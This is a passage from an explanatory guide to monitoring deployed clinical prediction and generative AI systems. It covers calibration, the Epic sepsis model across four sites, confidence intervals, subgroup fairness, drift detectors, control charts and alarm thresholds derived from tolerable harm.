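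Plain accuracy and the popular F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, can get worse when a model improves. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated the ADNEX model, its probabilities became more correct but its accuracy and F1 got worse, so a committee using either measure to judge the change would have rejected it.

### How a stable AUROC can hide a harmful change

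The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though no woman would then qualify for advanced surgery.

Suppose a software update to the sepsis alert halves every predicted risk, but the alert threshold stays the same. The hospital now gets 400 alerts a month, of which 180 are correct. The AUROC is unchanged and positive predictive value has risen from 30% to 45%, so the alert would appear to have improved in a report with only these two figures. But sensitivity has fallen from 60% to 36%, and 120 more patients a month develop sepsis without an alert.

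Real models have changed in similar ways. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody altered the models or their thresholds. One of them, a sepsis alert for the emergency department and wards, had an AUROC of 0.80 in validation and 0.79 in its first six months of use, a difference well within the margin of error. Its calibration slope fell from 0.99 to 0.86 over the same period, so anyone monitoring only the AUROC would have noticed the problem months late. By the time the slope had fallen to 0.69, the AUROC had dropped to 0.75.

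A fourth system, which predicted outcomes from scans, did not follow this pattern. Its AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.79, a larger drop than in the others, while its slope fell only to 0.89. The sepsis alert was in live use, so successful treatment may explain part of its apparent decline.

Two studies of survey data avoid that difficulty because nobody treated people on the basis of the scores. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* applied an unchanged 2016 model of severe tooth loss to later US surveys. By 2024, the AUROC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but the observed-to-expected ratio had fallen from 1.01 to 0.79. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, the AUROC and slope of a 2015 score stayed almost constant until 2023, but the observed-to-expected ratio varied between 0.83 and 1.02. A team that tracks the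 slope therefore also needs to track the intercept or the ratio.

*Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy* argues that an uncalibrated model can still rank patients for review, or run at a fixed threshold whose sensitivity and specificity researchers have established on external data. It can't support a rule that treats a predicted 0.3 as a 30% risk. This position is reasonable at launch, but the fixed threshold failed in the example of the halved scores, so the hospital has to keep checking sensitivity at that threshold.

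### Service measures and benefit to patients

Service measures don't require outcome labels, so a team can check them the same day. The basic measures are uptime, the number of runtime errors, the delay before a score appears, and the share of inputs that are missing. Averages can mislead here too, because 99% uptime still allows more than seven hours of failure a month, and the slowest 5% of messages can take a long time even when the median delay is short. The hospital should also count patients who never received a score, because most accuracy figures exclude them.

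Missing and late inputs can also be signs of declining accuracy. In the four systems Kopanitsa analysed, calibration got worse as the share of missing inputs rose. Recent vital signs and pending laboratory results accounted for much of the increase in missing inputs in the two acute-care systems. Calibration also got worse in three of the four systems as data arrived later, but changes in patient demographics were not clearly associated with it. This is one author's analysis of one organisation and shows association rather than cause, but counting missing inputs takes so little effort that it is worth doing without strong evidence.

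Patient benefit is a separate question from accuracy. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reviews deployments with very different results. After nurses at the University of California, San Diego began to receive alerts from a sepsis model called COMPOSER, in-hospital deaths among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points, equivalent to 22 more survivors in five months. An early-warning score at two Duke University hospitals generated 175,357 alerts, most of which nurses ignored, and had no clear effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care.

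Both studies compared the periods before and after launch, so other changes in the hospitals could have affected the results. A hospital that introduces an alert ward by ward, in random order, can compare wards that have it with wards that don't have it yet. The hospital has to plan this comparison before launch, because it can't be made once every ward has the alert.

### Epic's second sepsis model at four health systems

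Wong and colleagues' validation of Epic's second sepsis model shows how much these metrics can differ between hospitals. Each of the four health systems in the study had fine-tuned the model on its own past patients. The researchers collected the live scores it produced every 15 minutes for adults in the emergency department or on the wards. Across the four sites, 7,401 encounters met the research definition of sepsis. The researchers ignored scores from after sepsis began, and set the threshold at each site to give 60% sensitivity.

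| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 1,345 | 2,326 | 1,880 | 1,850 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold (out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
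| Median warning before clinicians suspected it | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The model had its highest AUROC at MetroHealth, but a larger share of its alerts was correct in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The model did better at sites where more patients already had sepsis in the emergency department. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis that begins later in a hospital stay is harder to predict.

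The last row changes the meaning of the 60%. On Epic's advice, the study discarded scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and excluded patients who met the sepsis definition in that hour. These patients made up 30.1% of the sepsis cases in Michigan. If they count as missed, the model gave advance warning in about 42% of cases in Michigan (60% of the remaining 69.9%) and about 54% at Emory. A hospital that wants to know how many of its sepsis patients the alert helps should use the figure that includes them.

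The second model was better than the first on every metric at every site. The first model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But false alarms were still a heavy burden. If staff responded to every score above the threshold, they would evaluate 24 to 69 scores for each one followed by sepsis within four hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts, but not the proportion that were false.

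The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives, and it can't show how the model performs without local fine-tuning. Its recommendation that every hospital validate the model on its own patients is well supported, given how much the sites' thresholds differed.

### How precise a monthly figure is

With thousands of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues could estimate sensitivity to within two or three points. A single hospital's monthly figure is less precise. An approximate 95% confidence interval for a proportion p measured on n cases is:

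p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For sensitivity, n is the number of patients with sepsis, not the 10,000 admissions, because the alert can miss a case only in a patient who has sepsis.

| Period or group | Sepsis cases | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 500 | 60% ± 4 points | 56% to 64% |
| One week | 115 | 60% ± 9 points | 51% to 69% |
| A subgroup in one month | 50 | 60% ± 14 points | 46% to 74% |

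In the bad month with the renamed lactate test, sensitivity was 45%, with an interval of about 41% to 49%, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop. A single week at 52% would be much weaker evidence, because its interval runs from 43% to 61% and includes the normal value. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many cases, so a team can't make its weekly figures as precise as its monthly ones by analysing the same patients more often.

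The confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error, and faulty outcome labels can shift the whole interval away from the true value. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Kopanitsa's sepsis system made 410,000 predictions about 26,000 patients, and an analyst who treated each prediction as an independent case would get an interval that is far too narrow. The formula becomes unreliable when either the number of cases caught or the number missed is below about ten, and the analyst should then use an exact or Wilson interval.

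### What small numbers mean for fairness

An overall average can hide poor performance in one group of patients, as Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. Monthly sensitivity figures for each group are often too imprecise to solve this problem.

Suppose 50 of the hospital's 500 monthly sepsis cases come from a minority group. The monthly confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity between that group and everyone else is also about ±14 points. If the alert's sensitivity really is 10 points lower for the minority group, most monthly reports will not show the gap clearly, and some will show a gap in the opposite direction. After a year the interval shrinks to about ±4 points and the gap should be obvious. By then the alert will have missed about 60 patients in that group whom it would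 have caught if it had worked equally well for them.

Wong and colleagues' data show how imprecise accuracy estimates can be for small subgroups. The Oregon site contributed more than 17 months of data and 2,326 sepsis cases, but only 53 of those patients were Black. An estimate of 60% sensitivity for them would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Emory's two months of data included 1,074 Black patients with sepsis, which would reduce the margin to about 3 points. The study's fairness audit found no major disparities by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those that followed from different sepsis rates, but this is weak reassurance for a group as small as Oregon's 53 patients.

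The audit also compared groups by AUROC and typical scores, not by sensitivity at the alert threshold. A model can rank patients equally well within two groups but give one group lower scores throughout, and so miss more of that group's cases. An audit of a live alert should therefore report sensitivity and calibration for each group.

A hospital can start checking a model's performance in small patient groups before a year has passed. It can report each group's figures over a rolling 12 months, with the number of cases beside them, and have clinicians read the records of patients the model missed in these groups every month. It can also compare groups on measures that do not require outcome data, such as the share of missing laboratory results. A group with 50 sepsis cases has about 1,000 admissions, enough to compare that share to within one or two percentage points. Some comparisons are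 impossible because the data do not exist. The Hospital for Sick Children, for example, checks its models by sex, age, language and neighbourhood income, but its records do not include race or ethnicity.

### Outcomes that arrive late, never or altered

All these accuracy figures depend on outcome labels. In Kopanitsa's study, labels took 1 to 3 days for transfers to intensive care, 3 to 14 days for sepsis and 2 to 8 weeks for a specialist diagnosis. If a hospital produces its monthly sepsis report on the first day of the next month, the report will lack some of the latest cases, and its figures will change as the remaining labels arrive. The hospital can avoid this by waiting two weeks, but any warning will then come later.

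Some outcomes cannot be observed, such as whether rejected loan applicants would have repaid or how rejected job candidates would have performed. Lenders and employers can therefore measure false acceptances but not false rejections, which are often the errors that harm people most. Sepsis has a milder version of this problem, because the research definition leaves out patients who never received cultures and antibiotics.

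The system can also alter outcomes, because a correct alert looks like a false alarm when treatment succeeds. Ansari and colleagues simulated this with a real model of patient deterioration. As clinicians treated more of the flagged patients and treatment worked more often, the apparent AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, far worse than guessing, although the model's predictions never changed. Only the negative predictive value, the share of patients without an alert who stay well, is free of this distortion, and only if the model influences care through its alerts alone.

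Good calibration after launch can therefore be a bad sign. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because using it changed nothing. If the sepsis alert works, the patients it flags should develop sepsis less often than predicted. When the observed-to-expected ratio falls, the monitoring team has to find out whether the model has got worse or treatment has improved.

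### Remedies and their assumptions

**Expert labelling of a random sample.** Clinicians can read a random selection of records and decide who had sepsis. The selection must include patients without an alert, because the missed cases are among them. When cases are rare, clinicians have to read many records to find a few missed ones. If they review 900 of the 9,000 patients without an alert and find 20 missed cases, the estimated total is 200, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 110 to 290. Even if the hospital knows the 300 correct alerts exactly, sensitivity could then be anywhere from 51% to 73%. Sampling more records from patients who scored just below the threshold, and weighting the results accordingly, makes better use of the clinicians' time.

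The method assumes that an expert can determine the correct label from the record. It helps when labels are late, or when they are missing but a record exists. It does not help when treatment has changed the outcome, because the record of a patient whose treatment prevented sepsis looks the same as that of a false alarm.

**Silent and withheld scoring.** In a silent trial, the model scores real patients but staff don't see the results, so the scores can't affect the outcomes. The Hospital for Sick Children runs a silent trial before every launch, for a period that depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. The trial's findings hold after launch only if patients and data stay similar. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that silent trials still vary widely in method and lack formal guidance.

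After launch, a hospital can withhold scores from a random group of patients and measure accuracy in that group. Ansari and colleagues point out that this amounts to a permanent randomised trial and raises ethical concerns once the alert is part of standard care. The method is also slow. If the hypothetical hospital withheld scores from 10% of patients, it would have only 50 sepsis cases a month to analyse and would need ten months to match the precision of its ordinary monthly figure.

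Running an old model silently behind a new one does not fully prevent alerts from affecting the measured results. Wong and colleagues ran the first Epic model this way, but the second model's alerts still influenced treatment and therefore the outcomes for both models.

**Proxy outcomes.** When an outcome takes a long time to observe, a team can monitor an earlier one instead. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests that a model of 30-day survival could be monitored by how well it predicts survival at five days. This assumes that the proxy and the real outcome stay closely related, and in the same way for every group. One widely used US tool predicted health costs as a proxy for health needs, and it underestimated the risk of Black patients because barriers to care had kept their spending low (Clinical Leader, 2026). Checking the tool's predictions against actual costs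 would not have revealed this problem.

Overall results, such as the hospital's sepsis deaths, are an even less reliable measure of accuracy. Deaths may fall because of the season, or fail to fall because staff distrust an accurate model.

**Estimates from the model's confidence.** If a model is well calibrated, its predicted risks can be used to estimate how often it is right before outcomes are known. Suppose the 1,000 patients with an alert have an average predicted risk of 30%, and the other 9,000 have an average of 2.2%. The hospital can expect about 300 correct alerts and 200 missed cases, which gives an estimated sensitivity of 60%.

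Estimating a model's performance from its confidence scores relies on those scores being calibrated, but neural networks are often overconfident. Correcting all their predictions by the same amount can leave large errors for rare outcomes. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) developed MOVAL, a tool that corrects each class separately and combines several measures of confidence. In tests on images acquired under different conditions, such as scans from another machine, its estimates had 43% less error than those of earlier methods on real-world classification tasks.

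No such tool can detect every kind of failure. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that these methods commonly assume that the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed. If a new infection causes sepsis without the usual fever, the model will rate those patients as low risk, and the estimated sensitivity will stay at 60% while the real sensitivity falls. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) concludes that estimating performance loss without labels is infeasible unless the analyst adds assumptions. Calibration failed first in most of Kopanitsa's systems, so a confidence-based estimate is best used as an early warning between checks against real outcomes.

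Ansari and colleagues propose a causal correction that adds back the cases that treatment prevented. Suppose the invented hospital now treats 500 more patients than before the alert, and treatment lowers each one's risk of sepsis by 20 percentage points. Treatment has then prevented about 100 cases. Adding them to both the 200 correct alerts and the 400 sepsis cases on record restores positive predictive value to its true level of 30% and sensitivity to 60%.

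In simulations, the corrected figures were close to the true ones. To use the method, the hospital needs a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect, but it cannot confirm from any data that it has accounted for every difference between treated and untreated patients. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, whereas Epic's model produces a new one every 15 minutes.

### Grading generative systems

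When a system writes clinical notes or answers questions, there is no single correct output to check against, so somebody has to grade samples of its work. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Canvas Medical does this for Hyperscribe, an agent that turns recorded consultations into updates to a patient's chart. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work for the company.

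Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 grading rubrics, two for each of 823 cases. They read the transcript and the patient's history, picked the best and worst of several notes, and listed what a good note should contain. This took a median of 18 minutes a case and 919 hours in total. Over seven versions of the software, the median score rose from 84% to 95%. Most of the gain came from switching to newer language models rather than from the company's own changes to prompts and data formats. About a quarter of the notes still scored 80% or less, which the median does not show. Clinicians also found it hard to write rubrics for treatment plans, where errors could be among the most harmful.

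A fixed set of cases is good for comparing versions, but a deployer also needs fresh samples from live use. If reviewers find serious errors in 10 of 200 randomly chosen notes, the error rate is 5%, give or take 3 percentage points. Reviewing those notes at 18 minutes each would take 60 hours. User comments take less work to gather and can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for. One clinician reported that Hyperscribe had recorded the psychiatric problems of a patient's father as the patient's own. But comments can't give an error rate. Error reports fell from 79% to 30% of the feedback on Hyperscribe over three months, which may have happened because the notes improved or because clinicians grew tired of reporting bad ones.

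Teams should count technical failures separately. In Hyperscribe's experiments, 6.6% of attempts to write a note had at least one error, but 99.6% eventually succeeded because the system retried automatically. A team that recorded only the eventual success rate could miss a rise in errors.

**Grading by another model.** A language model can grade thousands of outputs for little money, but it makes mistakes of its own. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats the grader like a diagnostic test. People and the model both grade the same calibration sample, which gives the grader's sensitivity (the share of good outputs it passes) and specificity (the share of bad outputs it fails). The corrected share of good outputs is then:

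(share passed + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader passes 90% of good notes but fails only 70% of bad ones. If it passes 78% of all notes, the true share of good notes is (0.78 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ 0.60, or 80%. The raw score is close to the true share here only by chance. If the true share falls to 60%, the grader will still pass 66% of notes, so the raw score will fall by only 12 points when the true share has fallen by 20.

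The accuracy of the correction depends on the human-graded sample. If people graded 100 bad notes to estimate the 70% specificity, that figure has a margin of error of 9 points, and the true share of good notes could be from about 76% to 83%. Grading more notes by machine will not narrow this range. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns against using one calibration sample for different models without justification, because the grader may be better at spotting one model's errors than another's. A deployer should therefore have people grade a new sample whenever the provider changes the underlying model.

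**Wrong answers and abstentions.** Question-answering systems can be right, be wrong or decline to answer, and a single accuracy figure does not separate the last two. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, the small open models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B were both right 38.80% of the time. Llama declined far more questions, so it was wrong only 30.00% of the time, compared with 58.67% for Gemma.

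Declining to answer also has a drawback, since staff soon stop using an assistant that rarely answers. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on concepts that do not exist, and the models that declined more of these questions also tended to decline more questions about real concepts. A test should therefore include questions about both real and invented concepts. Committees should also check what a "hallucination rate" is a percentage of. KGHaluBench calculates it over all questions, while PhantomBench calculates it over questions about invented concepts.

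Suppose a hospital's assistant receives 1,000 staff questions about drug doses. It answers 800 correctly and 50 incorrectly, and refuses 150. After an update, it answers 840 correctly and 140 incorrectly, and refuses 20. Accuracy has risen by four percentage points, but wrong answers have nearly tripled. The index in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, would fall from 75 to 70. That drop understates the harm because the index weights right and wrong answers equally, and a wrong answer about a dose can do far more harm than a right one does good.

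## Detecting drift and setting alarm thresholds

A bank that scores applicants on their risk of default within 12 months has to wait 12 months to learn how accurate the scores were. In the meantime, it can look for drift, a change after deployment in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them. Many drift checks need no outcome labels and can therefore give a warning within days. They also raise many false or unimportant alarms, so the monitoring team has to decide in advance how large a change deserves a response.

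### Kinds of drift

The definitions that Dolin and colleagues use each hold one part of the data fixed while another part changes.

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Sepsis example | Visible without labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input drift (covariate shift) | The mix of patients or measurements | The risk of a patient with given readings | The hospital opens a ward for the elderly | Yes |
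| Outcome drift (label shift) | How common the outcome is | The readings typical of patients with sepsis | Sepsis becomes more common in winter | Only as an estimate |
| Concept drift | The risk of a patient with given readings | The mix of readings | Earlier antibiotics make the same readings less dangerous | No |

The estimate for outcome drift relies on the model's past error rates. The invented sepsis alert normally flags 1,000 of 10,000 admissions a month, but say it starts to flag 1,263. If sensitivity and specificity have not changed, sepsis cases have doubled to 1,000, which would produce 600 correct alerts, plus 663 false ones among the other 9,000 patients. If specificity has fallen instead, the estimate is wrong, and reviewers can't tell which has happened from the alert count alone.

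A single event often combines the three types of drift. When the laboratory renamed its lactate test, the share of missing values jumped, which is input drift. Doctors tend to order lactate for patients they are worried about, so a missing value had been a mildly reassuring sign. After the change, values were missing for the sickest patients too. This altered the relationship between missing values and risk, which is concept drift.

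### Comparing old and new data

Banks most often measure input drift with the population stability index (PSI). The analyst sorts people into groups and compares each group's share when the model was developed (e, for expected) with its share now (a, for actual):

PSI = sum over all groups of (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e)

Suppose 50% of a hospital's patients were under 60 when it validated a model, 30% were 60 to 79, and 20% were 80 or older. The shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%. The youngest group adds −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 to the population stability index (PSI), the middle group adds nothing, and the oldest group adds 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041, so the PSI is 0.063. By the usual rule of thumb, the population counts as stable, because a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change. A value from 0.1 up to 0.25 means a small change, and 0.25 or more means a substantial one.

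A chi-square test on the same shares gives a very different impression. For each group, the analyst squares the difference between the actual and expected number of patients, divides by the expected number, and adds up the results. With 10,000 patients this is 1,000² ÷ 5,000 + 0 + 1,000² ÷ 2,000 = 700. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a value above 5.99 only 5% of the time, so the shift is highly significant. With 100 patients and the same shares, the value would be 7 and the shift barely significant.

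Both results are correct. The shift is real, and the PSI is small by convention. Neither result shows whether the model works for patients over 80, a group that has grown by half.

The PSI's fixed cut-offs also ignore sample size. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that the values produced by chance alone get smaller with more people and larger with more groups. With ten equal groups, the index would exceed 0.1 by chance about a third of the time for 100 patients, but would exceed even 0.002 less than 5% of the time for 10,000 patients. The index also becomes infinite if a group is empty in one of the two periods, which can happen when a hospital adds a new category to a form.

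The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares measurements such as lactate without sorting them into groups. For every possible value, the analyst finds the share of old patients and the share of new patients at or below it. The test statistic, D, is the largest gap between the two shares. If 70% of last year's patients had a lactate of 2 or less, only 64% of this month's do, and the gap is smaller everywhere else, then D is 0.06. To be significant at the 5% level, D must exceed

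1.36 × √((n₀ + n₁) ÷ (n₀ × n₁))

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two samples. The limit is 0.086 for two samples of 500 and 0.019 for two samples of 10,000, so the same gap sets off an alarm only in the larger hospital.

With large samples, the KS test is almost useless as an alarm on its own because it flags even tiny changes. In an example by du Pisanie and colleagues, a bank compares two samples of 100,000 customers, and the share of men has risen from 50% to 50.5%. The test gives a p-value of 0.15%, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large only 0.15% of the time, yet few bankers would call this population unstable.

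They suggest measures of the size of a change that do not depend on the number of customers. One is the overlap, which is the sum of the smaller of the two shares in each group. It is 90% in the hospital example and is easy to explain to a committee. Another is a weighted effect size, for which they recommend a limit of 0.1. The hospital's value is 0.15, so a shift classed as stable under the PSI would count as practically significant under this measure. Whether anybody investigates can therefore depend on which measure is used.

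A team can't use any of these measures to tell a change in the customers from a change in the way a bank records them. If a new lender checks the credit files of a whole population for marketing, for instance, everybody gains a credit enquiry and appears riskier. A team that tracks only the average score can also miss two shifts that cancel each other out, so it has to compare the inputs one by one as well.

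### Control charts

Comparing two samples is a poor way to detect a slow decline, because each month may differ only slightly from the baseline. Control charts, which come from factory quality control, track one figure over time.

The simplest control chart is the Shewhart chart, which sets limits three standard deviations either side of the normal value. The invented alert's sensitivity is normally 60%. With 500 sepsis cases a month, the standard deviation of the monthly figure is about 2.2 percentage points, so the lower limit is 53.4%. In the month with the renamed lactate test, sensitivity was 45%, far below the limit. If sensitivity instead fell to 57% and stayed there, the chart probably would not signal for more than a year.

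The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small shortfalls until they amount to something:

new total = previous total + (target − this month's result) − k, or 0 if that is negative

The allowance k stops ordinary variation from accumulating, and analysts usually set it at half the drop they want to detect. The alarm sounds when the total exceeds the limit h. Here the target is 60, k is 1 and h is 9, all in percentage points.

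| Month | Sensitivity | Shortfall minus k | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 57% | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 59% | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 56% | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 57% | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | 57% | 2 | 10 (alarm) |

No single month came near the Shewhart limit. If sensitivity had permanently dropped by three points, this CUSUM chart would take about five months on average to raise an alarm, and the Shewhart chart about 19. With no real change, the CUSUM chart would give false alarms more often, roughly every 23 years compared with every 60 for the Shewhart chart's lower limit, but either rate is acceptable for a single metric.

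A chart's in-control average run length is the average time to a false alarm, and its detection delay is the average time from a real change to the alarm. A team should know both before it adopts a chart. The calculations for both assume that monthly results are independent and that the normal value is stable. If sensitivity dips every winter, the chart will raise an alarm every winter unless its target varies with the season.

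A third type, the exponentially weighted moving average, gives recent months more weight and suits gradual changes. Teams can also chart differences between groups. *KAISEN* (2026) applies CUSUM to the fairness of clinical risk models, but describes this as an initial probe. Such a chart would be slow to detect changes when groups are small.

### Drift without harm, and harm without visible drift

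In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used the emergence of COVID-19 as a natural experiment. They analysed 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario, taken before and after the virus arrived. A monitor that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the first wave after a delay, although the model's average AUROC hardly changed.

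This is weaker evidence of harmless drift than it seems, since the AUROC can stay level while a model gets worse. When the researchers simulated a shift towards patients from one hospital site, other average scores also changed by less than 3%, but scores for individual diseases were more likely to change. A hospital that checked only the average after a drift alarm could have missed those changes.

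The experiments also show that drift detectors pick up some changes much more readily than others. With samples of 4,000 images, the detector caught a five-point rise in the share of patients aged 18 to 35, but the share of patients over 65 had to rise by 30 points before it was detected. The researchers could not explain the difference. The detector also caught an increase in male patients with 4,000 images but never with 500. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off in satellite images, where larger samples generally make detection more reliable but delay the alarm.

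*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) showed more directly that a drift alarm can detect a real change that doesn't affect a model's predictions. A neural network turns an X-ray into a long list of internal numbers, and its last layer combines these into predictions. Some changes to the internal numbers cancel out in that layer. The researchers made six such changes to two chest X-ray models. Every prediction stayed the same to 13 decimal places, and a monitor of the predictions raised no alarms, but a monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm all six times.

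They then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the prediction monitor in 52%. The changes reduced calibration error in 22 of the 60 combinations of model and alteration.

The opposite failure also occurred when the study directly shifted the predictions of two further models. The four larger shifts all worsened the Brier score and set off the prediction monitor, but the internal monitor never raised an alarm. The changes were artificial, and the first two models had fallen short of the study's own quality standard, so the percentages may not carry over to a working hospital, but the two kinds of alarm still call for different checks. An alarm about inputs or internal numbers is a reason to check the scanner and the data feed, while an alarm about predictions is a reason to check patients' results.

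Concept drift is the hardest kind to detect. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a drift that made a classifier vulnerable without any detectable shift in its most predictive inputs. A detector that used outcome labels also raised no alarm when those labels came a month late, which is unsurprising because the simulation covered only about 33 days. Monitoring patients' age and sex would also have given little warning of the decline in Kopanitsa's four systems.

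### False alarms from many tests and repeated tests

A hospital that tests 40 independent metrics every week at the 5% level can expect 40 × 0.05 = 2 false alarms a week, or about 100 a year, even if nothing has changed. The chance of at least one in a given week is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Engineers in the studies that Leest and colleagues reviewed complained of alert fatigue from false alarms like these. They blamed badly chosen thresholds and tests that compare two samples without taking into account what is normal.

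The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests. Each of the 40 metrics then triggers an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.00125, and the chance of any false alarm in a week drops to about 5%. But the correction also misses more real problems. If the alert's sensitivity fell from 60% to 55%, a single monthly test would detect the drop about 73% of the time at the 5% level, but only 23% of the time with the Bonferroni limit.

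The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The analyst sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.00125, the second smallest with 0.0025, the third with 0.00375, and so on. The largest p-value that falls within its limit triggers an alarm, as does every smaller one. If the four smallest are 0.0004, 0.001, 0.003 and 0.004 and the rest are above 0.05, Bonferroni gives two alarms and Benjamini–Hochberg gives four. For large monitoring systems, Dolin and colleagues recommend versions of the procedure that handle tests arriving one after another.

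Teams should also ask whether they need 40 alarms. A renamed laboratory test might disturb ten metrics at once, and ten alarms about the same fault are no more useful than one. The hospital could set alarms on the few metrics most closely linked to harm and keep the others on a dashboard to help find causes.

Repeated testing causes false alarms even with one metric. A weekly test at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Kore and colleagues' detector used an uncorrected 5% line over many dates, so an isolated dip below it would be weak evidence of drift. A control chart accounts for repeated testing through its run length. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) develops a test for continuous use that detects only excessive rises in a model's errors and keeps the chance of a false alarm below a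 set level.

**Text.** Generative systems add another difficulty, because nobody knows in advance which feature of the text will change. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, treat monitoring as a betting game. Before each new document, the software guesses what has changed, for instance that notes have become shorter. It then compares the new document with a set of old ones and updates its winnings:

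new winnings = (1 + previous winnings) × (1 + stake × return)

The return is positive if the document fits the guess better than the old ones did. Without a real change, no betting strategy has a positive expected return, so the winnings grow on average by at most the one unit added with each document. With the alarm set at 1,000 units, a false alarm therefore takes at least 1,000 documents on average, however often the software changes its guess. Strictly, the guarantee holds only as the set of old documents grows, but 30 were enough in the researchers' tests.

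They tried the method on notes from an AI scribe in the rheumatology department of the University of California, San Francisco, using the 60 days before and after a known model update. The betting methods detected the update much faster than monitors with fixed measures. One of the betting methods also described the change in words: doctors had become less likely to restructure the drafts or cut redundant text. The alarm was correct, and many of the rheumatologists thought the change was an improvement.

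### Deriving thresholds from tolerable harm

It is better to set an alarm threshold by first considering the harm an error would cause, then working out what value of the metric should trigger the alarm. The conventional thresholds, a 5% significance level and a PSI of 0.25, don't take into account how many people an error would hurt.

For each percentage point of sensitivity lost, the sepsis alert misses five more patients a month. Suppose clinicians estimate from past records that one in ten of these additional patients will suffer serious harm from late treatment, and the hospital decides to accept no more than five such harms a month. It can then accept at most 50 additional missed cases a month, or a drop of 10 percentage points, so sensitivity must not fall below 50%, the threshold the hospital chose before launch.

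But 50% is a limit on the true sensitivity, and the monthly figure varies by chance. If the true sensitivity were exactly 50%, the measured figure would be higher in about half of all months, and nobody would investigate in those months. To detect a true sensitivity of 50% in 95% of months, the hospital has to act when the measured figure is below about 54%. While the true sensitivity is at its normal 60%, this threshold would cause a false alarm only about once in 27 years.

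One threshold is rarely enough. A figure just above it gets no attention and a nearly identical figure just below it sets off a full investigation. The hospital could use three levels:

| Level | Trigger in a month | Reason | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Below 56%, or CUSUM total above 9 | Unusual if sensitivity is still 60% | Check the inputs and the most recent cases |
| Review | Below 54% | True sensitivity may be at the tolerable limit of 50% | Investigate at once and consider extra screening |
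| Stop | Below 44% | True sensitivity may be 40%, no better than the nurses' old checklist | Go back to the checklist |

At the watch level, the monthly figure alone will trigger a false alarm about once every two and a half years, which is acceptable because responding takes little effort. The stop level depends on what the hospital would use in place of the alert. If it had no checklist, a poor alert might still be better than none, and the stop level should be lower.

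If labels and decisions take six weeks, an extra 50 missed cases a month become 75 before the hospital acts. If it can't accept 75, it needs a tighter trigger or a measure that gives results sooner. A small hospital with 50 sepsis cases a month instead of 500 would have to set the review trigger at 62%, which is above the alert's normal sensitivity, so most months would set it off. Such a hospital has to pool several months of data, share data with other hospitals or rely more on reading individual cases.

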